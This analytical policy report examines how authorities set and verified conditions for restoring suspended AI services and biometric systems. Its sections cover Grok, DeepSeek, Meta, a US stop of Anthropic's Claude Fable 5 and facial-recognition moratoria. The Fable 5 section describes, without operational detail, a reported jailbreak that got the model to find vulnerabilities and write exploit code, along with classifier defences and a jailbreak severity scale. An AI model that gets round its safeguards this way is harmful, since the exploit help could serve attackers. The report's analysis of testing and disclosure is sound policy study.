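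Geoblocking also leaves a gap that no test inside the three countries would reveal. Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reported that Indonesia's complaint concerned photographs of Indonesian residents. A geoblock depends on the location of the person making the image, so it does not protect an Indonesian whose photograph someone alters in a country without the restriction. The Malaysian block had the same weakness, because it covered only Grok, and images made abroad could still circulate on X. To protect the people in the photographs, the governments needed a change that applied worldwide.

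None of the three governments is known to have blocked Grok a second time. The Star's *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos* (2026) reported that Malaysia had also announced legal action in January, arguing that X and xAI could be liable for images users made because the companies controlled Grok's design and safeguards. The MCMC's statement on lifting the block, as Bernama carried it, does not mention the case. A ruling on that argument would have mattered more than the block because it would have applied whether or not X kept its promises.

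### DeepSeek: an investigation during the stop

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) knew more about DeepSeek when downloads resumed than the three governments knew about Grok. It investigated during the ten-week suspension and announced its findings on 24 April 2025, four days before the app returned to the stores.

The commission found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without asking for consent or disclosing the transfers. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine's services to improve security and the app's interface, but the commission concluded that this did not require sending users' prompts. Users also could not refuse to have their prompts used for training, and DeepSeek had not checked whether users were under 14, although Korean law gives special protection to the data of children that young.

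DeepSeek corrected several of these points during the investigation. By the time the app returned, DeepSeek had added the new privacy policy, the opt-out and an age check, and the commission could confirm all three by opening the app. The deletion of the prompts was still unverified, and would be hard to verify at any time because another company held the copies in another country. The commission would probably have to rely on a written statement that the copies had been deleted.

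The promise had stronger legal force than those in the Grok cases. The commission issued a corrective recommendation, which a company has ten days to accept. Under Korean law, acceptance gives the recommendation the effect of an order, and the company must report within 60 days on how it has carried it out. So although the app was back before the remedy was finished, the company had a legal duty to finish it and a deadline for doing so.

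The Korean suspension blocked only new downloads, so DeepSeek kept its existing users there and faced limited pressure, but it negotiated anyway. In Italy it faced a wider order and did not engage, so the severity of a suspension cannot by itself explain whether a company cooperates. DeepSeek may have cared more about the Korean market or found the Korean demands easier to meet.

### Meta in Brazil: a plan with a part held back

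On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using personal data from its platforms to train generative AI. Meta had changed its privacy policy on 26 June to allow such training. The ANPD used a preventive measure, an urgent order it can issue before finishing an investigation, and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta failed to comply.

The ANPD's preliminary objections were close to the Garante's. Meta appeared to rely on an unsuitable legal basis, had not explained the change clearly, made it too hard for people to object, and was using the data of children and teenagers without proper safeguards. Meta had five working days to prove that it had complied. The ANPD refused Meta's request to reconsider but gave it more time to prove this. In mid-July Meta switched off some of its generative AI features in Brazil.

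The fine can hardly explain Meta's cooperation. If Meta had ignored the order for all 59 days it was in force, it would have owed about 3 million reais, or roughly half a million dollars, which is trivial for a company of its size. The order probably hurt Meta more by delaying products. The company launched its assistant, Meta AI, in Brazil only in October, after the suspension had ended.

On 30 August the ANPD approved Meta's compliance plan and suspended its order. The plan required Meta to notify Facebook and Instagram users about the training by email and in the apps, and to offer a simpler objection form that people without an account could also use. Meta could then train on adults' data, but not on data from the accounts of people under 18 until the ANPD had decided that question in its continuing investigation.

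The last condition is the most useful feature of the Brazilian settlement. The ANPD lifted the suspension only for the problem that notices and forms could largely fix. They could not fix the use of teenagers' data, so the ANPD barred Meta from training on it at all rather than rely on a promise to treat it carefully. The exclusion was still imperfect, since an adult's public posts can include pictures of children, and some children lie about their age when they open an account.

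Still, the ANPD approved only a plan, and users received the notices after the decision. As with ChatGPT, the authority could check the notices and the form from outside, but not what Meta did with objections. Meta's pause in the EU over similar training lasted much longer, partly because the company waited for an opinion from Europe's privacy regulators. Brazil moved faster by settling the terms of notice and objection first and leaving the investigation open.

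### Did the authorities reward letters?

Critics can fairly object that these authorities restored access in exchange for documents. Malaysia is the clearest example, because it had demanded effective safeguards, but when it lifted the block it announced confirmation from the same company whose safeguards had been inadequate. A company that learns from this will put its effort into written assurances rather than safeguards. A public declaration that the problem is solved also makes it harder for other governments to insist that it isn't.

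The argument for conditional access is that it keeps the company answerable, because a company whose service is back could lose its users again, whereas a blocked one has already suffered the penalty. The authority can also watch the remedy work under normal use, which it can't do while the service is off. A long block also has drawbacks. Grok is a general chatbot, and most people who lost access had presumably never asked it to undress anyone. Trajano warns that national bans may push users to circumvent them, or move harmful content to places with less regulation.

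This reply is right in principle, but it depends on someone checking for breaches. A threat to restore a block has little force if the authority can't discover a breach, or if the company expects it to ignore one to avoid the embarrassment of admitting that it lifted the block too early. The Indonesian ministry promised the continuous tests this requires, but it would take test results to show that it ran them. Without those results, the absence of a second block could mean that there were no further breaches in Indonesia or that nobody checked. The same goes for Malaysia and the Philippines.

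The objection applies much less to South Korea and Brazil. The PIPC investigated before the service returned and made the unfinished work a legal duty with a deadline. The ANPD in effect kept its order in force for the group it was most worried about. Both authorities still accepted promises about things they could not see, but they did not rely on those promises alone.

A better check of Grok would have taken few people and little time. Nine reporters took about five days, in two rounds, to run 98 prompts and count the results. A regulator could have done the same from inside the country before lifting the block, published the count, and repeated the test a month later. It could have kept the prompts private so that xAI could not block them one by one. The regulator would also have had to decide in advance how many failures it would tolerate, and none of the three governments announced such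 a figure.

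## Terms settled after the stop: the United States and Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped two AI models made by Anthropic, an American developer, without publishing any condition for their return. The government and Anthropic settled the terms over the next 18 days, mostly in private. Unlike the earlier cases, which concerned personal data or fake images of real people, this one concerned the help a hacker could get from a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable at the time.

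### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies and institutions use the model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

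On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and the administration had asked it for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which cited reporting by Politico. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

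Officials spent much of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls and argued that the officials had misunderstood the problem. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied wherever the person lived and included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

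The order did not restrict American users. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and institutions, including their foreign staff, as ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 was available again worldwide. Some web pages wrongly date the return to 18 June, but *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank CNAS published on 26 June, described Fable 5 as still unavailable.

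Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. The government could limit the risk from Mythos 5 by choosing who used it, but Fable 5 was open to the public and depended on its classifiers. Approving a list of users was apparently quicker than approving a technical repair, but it was also less transparent. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, complained that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies.

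### Did the order state a lifting condition?

No published account of the 12 June letter includes a condition for lifting the suspension. Lutnick wrote that the licence requirement would apply "until further notice" and explained how to apply for a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg. A licence would have permitted particular exports while the order stayed in force, but it would not have ended the suspension.

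Anthropic also learned little from the letter about what to fix. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but Reuters reported that he cited a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reports can be right if he named a general danger without giving evidence for it. Anthropic likewise complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received no specific details.

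The closest thing to a condition for lifting the restriction came a day later, in an X post by David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. He wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). But Sacks had not issued the order, and he presented his account as what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government, so Anthropic could not treat his post as a commitment by the Commerce Department.

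The actual terms emerged in talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Anthropic's technical staff went to the department on 15 June, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. When he released Mythos 5 to selected organisations on 26 June, he wrote of "significant progress" and had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Zimmermann (2026), in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*, also reported this finding. Reuters noted that it was unclear what the safeguards were.

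Only the letter of 30 June brought a public list. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to three things:

- to detect and address security risks in the models proactively;
- to work diligently with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to tell the government about any malicious activity.

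The public learned the terms on the day the suspension ended, whereas the Garante published its list for ChatGPT 17 days before the service returned. None of the three terms, as Reuters quoted them, has a deadline or a test. They also go beyond the original complaint, because the government stopped two models over a reported flaw in one and obtained a promise about future releases.

An authority that publishes its condition at the start limits what it can reasonably ask for later. Keeping the condition open lets it respond to what it learns, which is useful when it doesn't yet understand the problem. But then the company can't tell when it has done enough, and outsiders can't tell whether the authority got what it needed or gave up. This suspension was short, so an unpublished condition doesn't always cause delay, though it might have here if Anthropic had been less willing to negotiate.

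### The remedy and its cost

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its safeguards now blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the answer would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the safeguards block a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

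The figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic did not say how many attempts the figure was based on, or give a rate for reworded versions of the technique. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic blocked that technique, but weak evidence of how hard it would be to find another.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. This was more outside checking than the Malaysian regulator announced before it let Grok return. But the account of CAISI's verdict comes from Anthropic, which wrote that the researchers agreed both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Since the reported praise also covers the old safeguards, which the government had just found inadequate, it doesn't show how much the new classifier added.

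Anthropic's post gives the 99% figure without attributing it to CAISI. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) made the check look stronger by reporting that CAISI had confirmed the figure.

Anthropic acknowledged that its repair, the new classifier, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it published no rate. It had already set Fable 5 to refuse many probably harmless requests in order to catch more dangerous ones, and the new classifier added to those refusals. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that within days users were complaining of tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. The biology complaints may have had another cause, because the new classifier was for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised to reduce the errors but gave no date.

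The company also made promises about future conduct, in more detail than Lutnick's letter. It would give government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the partners could test both before a broad release. It would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it built in response. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research.

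It is unclear how much of this resulted from the suspension. Anthropic wrote that the commitments combined existing work with new proposals, and it had been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. President Trump had also signed an executive order on 2 June creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show frontier models to the government before release. The classifier is the clearest change, because Anthropic built it in response to the reported flaw.

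### The two accounts

Most public information about the dispute comes from people with a stake in it. The table separates the parties' claims from other evidence.

| Question | Government side | Anthropic's side | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the jailbreak serious? | Sacks: yes, because it gave access to a cyberweapon | No, because weaker models could do the same | Over 80 security executives and experts backed Anthropic; CNAS called the severity contested |
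| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Sacks: Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Amodei argued that officials had misunderstood | CNAS: Anthropic did not immediately do either |
| How much evidence was there? | Sacks: a report from a credible partner of both sides | Only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak by 12 June | CNAS: reports of jailbreaks by Amazon and several other companies |
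| Did suspected Chinese access matter? | Lutnick cited a risk of foreign military use | Officials did not raise it when discussing the jailbreak | An unnamed source told Semafor that it was part of the reason |

The government's official statements are less detailed than Sacks's. Besides the letters, a Commerce Department spokesperson said on 26 June that the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*). Lutnick posted on 30 June that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). In these statements, neither accused Anthropic of refusing anything. An unnamed senior official came closest to Sacks's charge, blaming the company's "recklessness" in its response to the concerns (Lawrence,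 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Amodei probably did refuse to withdraw the model, but the claim that he refused to fix it is probably misleading. According to a person close to Anthropic, officials first contacted him around noon, and he joined the discussions within about an hour and a quarter. That left roughly four hours before the letter arrived. Anthropic could have switched off Fable 5 in that time, as it did that evening, but it could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier.

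Anthropic has given the more specific evidence about severity. It reported that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. The models included its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had a financial interest in this result, since it had filed for a stock market listing and its best product was offline, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. Sacks answered that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon must be serious, which does not address the comparison.

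The government had a reasonable argument for acting first. On 12 June officials knew that someone had got past a barrier Anthropic had called very strong, and they could not know how much further the technique would go. Anthropic's comparison shows what the model did in the reported tests, but ruling out anything worse took longer. The government could still have used those first days to list what it wanted tested.

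The ending counts as compliance and lifting, because Lutnick took the last step and cited commitments that Anthropic had made during the suspension. The new classifier was also a real change, which a pure reversal would not have required. A sceptic could still call it a reversal, since competition may well have affected the timing. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* described investors' warnings that the freeze was helping Chinese rivals catch up, and both Lutnick and his department mentioned American leadership when they eased the controls.

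The legal basis was uncertain too. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and an export control expert told Reuters that this was the first use of that power. Other specialists doubted that the law applied, because users reach these models over the internet and Anthropic does not ship them abroad. These doubts made little practical difference because Anthropic complied the same evening.

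### Why "no jailbreak" could not be the condition

If the government had required Anthropic to show that nobody could jailbreak Fable 5, the model could never have returned. A classifier learns from examples which requests to block. As CNAS explains, no set of examples can make it perfectly accurate, so some harmful requests will always get through. Even when testers stop finding jailbreaks, they can't prove that none remain.

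Even well-protected models have been jailbroken. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that over 1,700 hours of attacks on its defences had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, but testers still found narrower ones. In April the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours, according to Anthropic's published document about the model. A ban on all jailbreaks would therefore have ruled out both Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 before Amazon reported anything.

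Anthropic warned that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but CNAS independently reaches the same technical premise. A developer can reduce jailbreaks by blocking more requests, but this also turns away more legitimate users, and only a model that answered nothing would be certain to meet the standard.

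Sacks asked only for a patch to one jailbreak, and no official is known to have demanded perfection. That condition was achievable but too narrow to be of much use. Anthropic could have met it while a far worse jailbreak remained open, and the condition did not cover what would happen when someone found the next one.

### Turning severity into a condition

Anthropic's answer was a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it began to draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

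- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for results that match an expert's work or greatly speed it up.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
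- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

The rater adds the scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the rating stops at CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise the rater may raise the provisional level, for instance when no repair is possible soon, but may not lower it.

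An authority could use the draft's CJS levels to write a condition that a company can meet. For example, it might lift a suspension once CAISI confirms that no known jailbreak rates above CJS-1, and require the company to close any new one above that level by a set deadline. CJS-1 is only an example, since the draft does not say at what level a government should stop a model. CAISI would only have to rate the jailbreaks it knows about, which it can do, and not prove that no others exist.

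Applying the scale to the Amazon report would have narrowed the dispute to whether Fable 5 could do anything in the report that other available models could not, which both sides could test. If Anthropic is right that it could not, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. If government testers found something that only Fable 5 could do, the score would rise, and the other three scores would matter too.

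The scale's weakness is its heavy dependence on comparison with existing tools. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. That is sensible for a single well-known flaw, but less reassuring for hacking ability in general. As rival models improve, the same dangerous help from Fable 5 would score lower, so a condition tied to the scale would become easier to meet even though attackers had become stronger.

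It also matters who does the rating, because the companies drafting the scale include developers whose models it would cover. CNAS proposes a similar set of four measures but would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each jailbreak, try it on models across the industry and rate it. The government would then match its response to the rating, from a simple patch to cutting off public access. CNAS also considers whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or through long tasks that the model carries out by itself, a distinction that Anthropic's draft does not score separately.

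Any condition based on known jailbreaks also depends on people reporting them. Anthropic opened a programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 that lets anyone submit without a confidentiality agreement and report the same flaw to other developers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* judged the programme much more transparent than usual but too narrow, because it covers only cybersecurity. The programme also does not pay researchers for their reports.

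## Moratoria that are extended or become permanent

Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks, but other suspensions that began as temporary have lasted for years. Whoever imposed a suspension may renew it when it is due to expire, as the Italian parliament has done with facial recognition in public places. A suspension may also have a condition for lifting that only someone else can meet, such as Microsoft's requirement that there be a national law. Or the authority may make the suspension permanent, as New York State did when it turned a moratorium in its schools into a ban on facial recognition, and as the Irish regulator did when it accepted a lasting undertaking from X.

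| Stop | What would end it | Who could bring that about | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: police use of Rekognition | A sunset date in June 2021 | Nobody had to act | Amazon removed the date |
| Microsoft: facial recognition for US police | A national law | Congress | Congress passed no such law |
| Italy: facial recognition in public places | A law on the subject, or a sunset date | Parliament | Three end dates so far, the latest in December 2027; separate police rules since September 2026 |
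| New York: biometric technology in schools | The education commissioner's authorisation, after a study | The commissioner | A ban on facial recognition; schools decide on the rest |
| Ireland: X's training of Grok on EU posts | A court ruling or a settlement | The High Court, or the DPC and X | A permanent undertaking |

### Amazon and Microsoft: waiting for Congress

When Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its facial recognition software in June 2020, a federal law looked possible. Americans were protesting against police violence after the killing of George Floyd, and Democrats in Congress had put limits on facial recognition into a police reform bill. The limits included a ban on using the technology with officers' body cameras, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The bill passed the House but never the Senate, and Congress has still not passed a general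 law on police use of facial recognition.

Even that bill might not have met Microsoft's condition, because its limits applied only to federal officers, and most American police work for cities, counties and states. Microsoft would have decided whether such a law was enough.

A condition that depends on a third party prevents a company from ending a suspension with a letter of promises, the way X did with Grok. The drawback is that improving the product doesn't meet the condition either. Police would have been no closer to getting Microsoft's software back if the company had halved its error rate.

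The companies also did not have to help bring about a law, although they could influence its content. Vanian (2020), in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, reported a critic's prediction that Amazon would spend the year lobbying for rules that suited the industry. In May 2021, with no law imminent, Amazon removed the end date without publishing a condition for lifting the moratorium.

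When Amazon extended its moratorium, The Independent noted that most police departments bought face-scanning software from lesser-known firms. Police could therefore manage without Amazon and Microsoft, and had little reason to press Congress. The two moratoria affected who sold the technology more than how much police used it. The ACLU welcomed Amazon's extension but asked governments to end police use of the technology, whichever company sold it.

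The scope of Amazon's moratorium became an issue again in January 2024, when a US Justice Department inventory of AI projects listed an early-stage FBI project using Rekognition, with the stated purpose of searching images and video for things like weapons and nudity. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium, which it described as covering police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. This is narrower than the 2020 announcement, which referred to police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology in general. The FBI project may well have complied with both versions, but outsiders could not check, and Amazon alone decided what its moratorium covered.

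Microsoft put its moratorium in its product terms, which barred US police departments from using its Azure facial recognition services, directly or through someone else. In 2024 it added a similar bar to the terms for its Azure OpenAI Service. Customers can check a contract term more easily than a press statement, but Microsoft can still change its terms at any time. Both companies referred to police departments, so it is unclear whether they meant to include federal agencies.

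### Italy: a moratorium with three end dates

In late 2021 Italy's parliament suspended the installation and use of video surveillance with facial recognition in places open to the public. The moratorium was to last until parliament passed a law on the subject, or until the end of 2023 at the latest. Parliament passed no such law, so it extended the moratorium to the end of 2025 and later to the end of 2027.

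The moratorium has always had exceptions. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of campaign groups that includes Amnesty International Italia, explains that the owner of a cinema or supermarket may not install such a system. Police may use one to prevent or prosecute crime if the Garante gives a favourable opinion, and judicial authorities don't need that opinion. According to the coalition, the moratorium covers only searches of recorded video. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, bans identifying people in real time, and a country can exempt its police from parts of that ban only by passing a national law.

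Each year the Italian government issues a decree, known as the Milleproroghe ("thousand extensions"), that postpones expiring deadlines. It issued the last one on 31 December 2025, the day the moratorium ran out, without extending the moratorium. Members of parliament added the latest extension by amendment, and a committee approved the change in February, as a senator from the opposition Democratic Party announced in Adnkronos' *Milleproroghe* (2026).

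The amended decree took effect on 1 March, according to *Legge 27 febbraio 2026, n. 26* in Italy's official journal (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026). Parliament's amendments to a decree apply only from the day after publication, under a rule printed with the consolidated text (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026). The moratorium therefore seems to have lapsed for two months, although Assodigitale's *Italia proroga il divieto sul riconoscimento facciale* reported that the extension had avoided a legal gap. A shop that installed a system in January or February would apparently have faced only general data protection law, which the coalition considers weaker.

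The government has since written rules for the police. Legislative Decree 160 took effect on 30 September 2026 and allows real-time identification with a judicial authority's permission, as NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported. At some places and events, police systems may also link visitors' facial images to the identity details on their tickets, according to Studio Cataldi's *IA* (2026). Police may run facial recognition on those images only after a crime, and the system deletes the data after seven days.

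It is unclear how this affects the moratorium. The rules on police use in the June draft of the decree, Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), do not mention it. They would have let venue managers install the cameras and lend them to the police free of charge. That seems to conflict with a moratorium on installation, unless the decree counts as the law that parliament had been waiting for. Because the draft rules covered only police purposes, the decree most likely now governs the police, while shops and cinemas remain under the moratorium until the end of 2027.

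The new rules on searching recorded video may protect people less than the moratorium did. In *Osservazioni sullo schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, Paolucci (2026) told a parliamentary committee that the draft decree made a police officer responsible for these searches, without requiring outside approval or listing which crimes were serious enough to justify them. The draft required the interior ministry to assess the risks and consult the Garante beforehand, but one assessment could cover all similar systems.

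The government may have changed this in the version it approved in August. Fanpage.it's *Riconoscimento facciale per la Polizia, ok dal cdm alle nuove regole sull’IA* reported that officers who search recorded video have 24 hours to ask for a prosecutor's approval. If that is correct, the change largely resolves Paolucci's objection. But the June draft had a 24-hour limit for urgent real-time searches, and Fanpage.it may have mistaken that rule for one about recorded video.

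The Garante approved the draft on condition that the law define when police may keep data they collected without permission. The August version still didn't define this, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*.

### New York: a study, a decision and a ban

In December 2020 New York State barred its schools from buying or using any biometric technology, including facial recognition, fingerprint readers and systems that recognise people by their walk. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Update on the Commissioner of Education’s Determination* explains that the moratorium was to last until the state's education commissioner authorised the technology, and at least until 1 July 2022. The law also required a study, which the state's Office of Information Technology Services wrote with help from the education department.

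The July date was the earliest the moratorium could end, so the moratorium continued when that date passed without a decision. The commissioner, Betty Rosa, took almost 15 months longer to decide, but her delay did not create a gap like the one in Italy.

Campus Safety's *New York Lifts Ban on Most Biometrics in Schools* (2023) reported the study's finding that the risks of facial recognition in schools may outweigh its benefits. JURIST's *New York bans the use of facial recognition technology in schools* (2023) omitted the "may", reporting that the risks to students' privacy outweighed the potential security benefits. The cautious version fits Rosa's order better, since she noted, according to Newsday, that there was little information about using facial recognition to detect and prevent violent incidents. The ban therefore seems to rest more on a lack of proof that the technology would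 protect students than on proof that it had harmed them.

Rosa made the decision herself on 27 September 2023, after considering the study. Her order bans schools from buying or using facial recognition (New York State Education Department, 2023). Schools can decide locally whether to use other biometric technology, once they have considered privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. Some schools had bought facial recognition with state bond money before the moratorium. They had to stop using it and certify that they had done so, so the department relied at least partly on the schools' own statements.

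WAMC's *New York state bans facial recognition technology in schools* (2023) and the Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023) describe the same order, and both headlines are accurate despite being almost opposite. Rosa extended the moratorium on facial recognition by making it permanent, but reversed it for fingerprint readers without requiring their makers to change anything.

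The split also suggests that the original moratorium was broader than it needed to be. The state's school boards association objected to it in 2020, and the security industry complained that it covered all biometric technology regardless of purpose. A moratorium on facial recognition alone would have let schools use fingerprint readers during those nearly three years, although in 2020 the legislature did not yet have the study that distinguished between the two technologies.

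### X: permanent but narrow

On 8 August 2024, X gave the Irish High Court an undertaking not to train Grok on certain personal data, and on 4 September it agreed to keep to this permanently. As the Irish regulator, the DPC, described it, the permanent undertaking covers only personal data in the public posts of EU and EEA users that X processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024.

The dates refer to when X processed the posts, not when people wrote them, so the undertaking can protect a post written in 2015. Its terms do not cover posts that X first processed after 1 August or posts by users outside Europe. The DPC also did not announce that X would retrain the versions of Grok already trained on the data.

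The case ended without a ruling on whether X had a legal basis for the training. The DPC instead asked the European Data Protection Board for a general opinion on AI models and personal data, which Meta was also waiting for during its own pause. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into how X trained Grok on Europeans' public posts. The undertaking had covered less than three months of processing, and the DPC still had to decide whether X could lawfully train on everything else.

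The settlement was still useful because it kept the disputed data out of further training without the wait for a final decision. But X gave up only data it had already processed, which probably made a permanent promise easy to make.

### Unresolved risk, or nobody's job?

An extension may mean that the original risk never went away, which is how the ACLU interpreted Amazon's. In a statement published by ACLU of Washington (2021), Nathan Freed Wessler described the threats from police facial recognition as "identical today" to those of a year earlier, and pointed to the false arrests of several Black men. The arrests are good evidence that police use was still causing harm, but weaker evidence about Rekognition, since most departments used other companies' software. Amazon had not announced any test that Rekognition had to pass during the year, so the extension doesn't show that Rekognition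 failed one.

Italy's parliament also had little evidence when it extended its moratorium. Assodigitale reported that the coalition had asked, without success, for a yearly report to parliament on the error rates of the systems in use. The authorities had also repeatedly cited state secrecy when the coalition asked how police were using the technology. The risk may have been just as high in 2026 as in 2021, but parliament did not have the figures to show this.

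The other explanation, that nobody had a duty to resolve the risk, fits these cases better. Amazon and Microsoft did not have to improve their products, and Congress did not have to legislate. The Italian parliament had set itself a date, but the only consequence of missing it was that someone had to propose another extension. The government wrote the police rules only after parliament instructed it, in a law of September 2025, to do so within 12 months. It met that deadline, but it also had its own reason to hurry, because without a national law its police could not use real-time identification.

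New York is the exception because the legislature required a study and named the official who would decide. The resulting ban on facial recognition reflects an official judgement that the risk was too high, but nobody had a duty to reduce that risk. Rosa's order does not name an error rate or a level of proven benefit at which she would reconsider, so a supplier with a better system has no target to meet. A later commissioner could presumably authorise the technology anyway.

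An extension can also be convenient for both sides, which neither reading takes into account. The Italian coalition wants a total ban on biometric identification, both in real time and on recorded video, but it welcomed the extension to 2027 as a minimum level of protection. People who want to use the technology can accept an extension too, because it will expire. A parliament that can't agree on a permanent rule may therefore renew a moratorium even when it has a fairly good idea of the risk. Italy's parliament will face the same choice about shops and cinemas before the end of 2027.

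## Bans that lapse or are reversed

Italy's parliament kept renewing its moratorium on facial recognition, but California's legislature let its narrower ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expire in 2023. Virginia's legislature repealed its suspension in 2022, and the New Orleans city council added exceptions to its own the same year. Police can sometimes get around a ban that is still in force by using someone else's system. None of these outcomes requires a finding that the technology has become safer or more accurate.

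### California: two votes short

In 2019 California barred police from using facial recognition with body cameras or their footage. The law also barred police from asking another agency or a company to run the search. Supporters argued that the public had been promised body cameras as a check on police misconduct, not as a way to identify everyone an officer walks past.

The bill originally had no end date. The state senate first added a sunset date of 2027 and then changed it to 1 January 2023, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigned for the ban. *Police body cams should not be tools of surveillance*, a 2022 Hawaii Tribune-Herald editorial, attributed the time limit to pressure from police agencies. If so, the three-year limit was a political compromise, not an estimate of how long fixing the technology would take.

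The Tenth Amendment Center reported that the ban led San Diego's regional facial recognition system, which more than 30 agencies used, to shut down on the day the law took effect.

In 2022 Senator Steven Bradford proposed making the ban permanent. His bill failed on 26 May with 19 votes for and nine against, as FastDemocracy's *SB 1038* (2022) shows. A bill in California needs a majority of all 40 senators, or 21 votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The senate then voted 38 to 0 to let Bradford try again, which suggests that at least ten senators could have voted on the bill and chose not to. The next day the bill went to the inactive file, where it stayed, and the ban expired seven months later.

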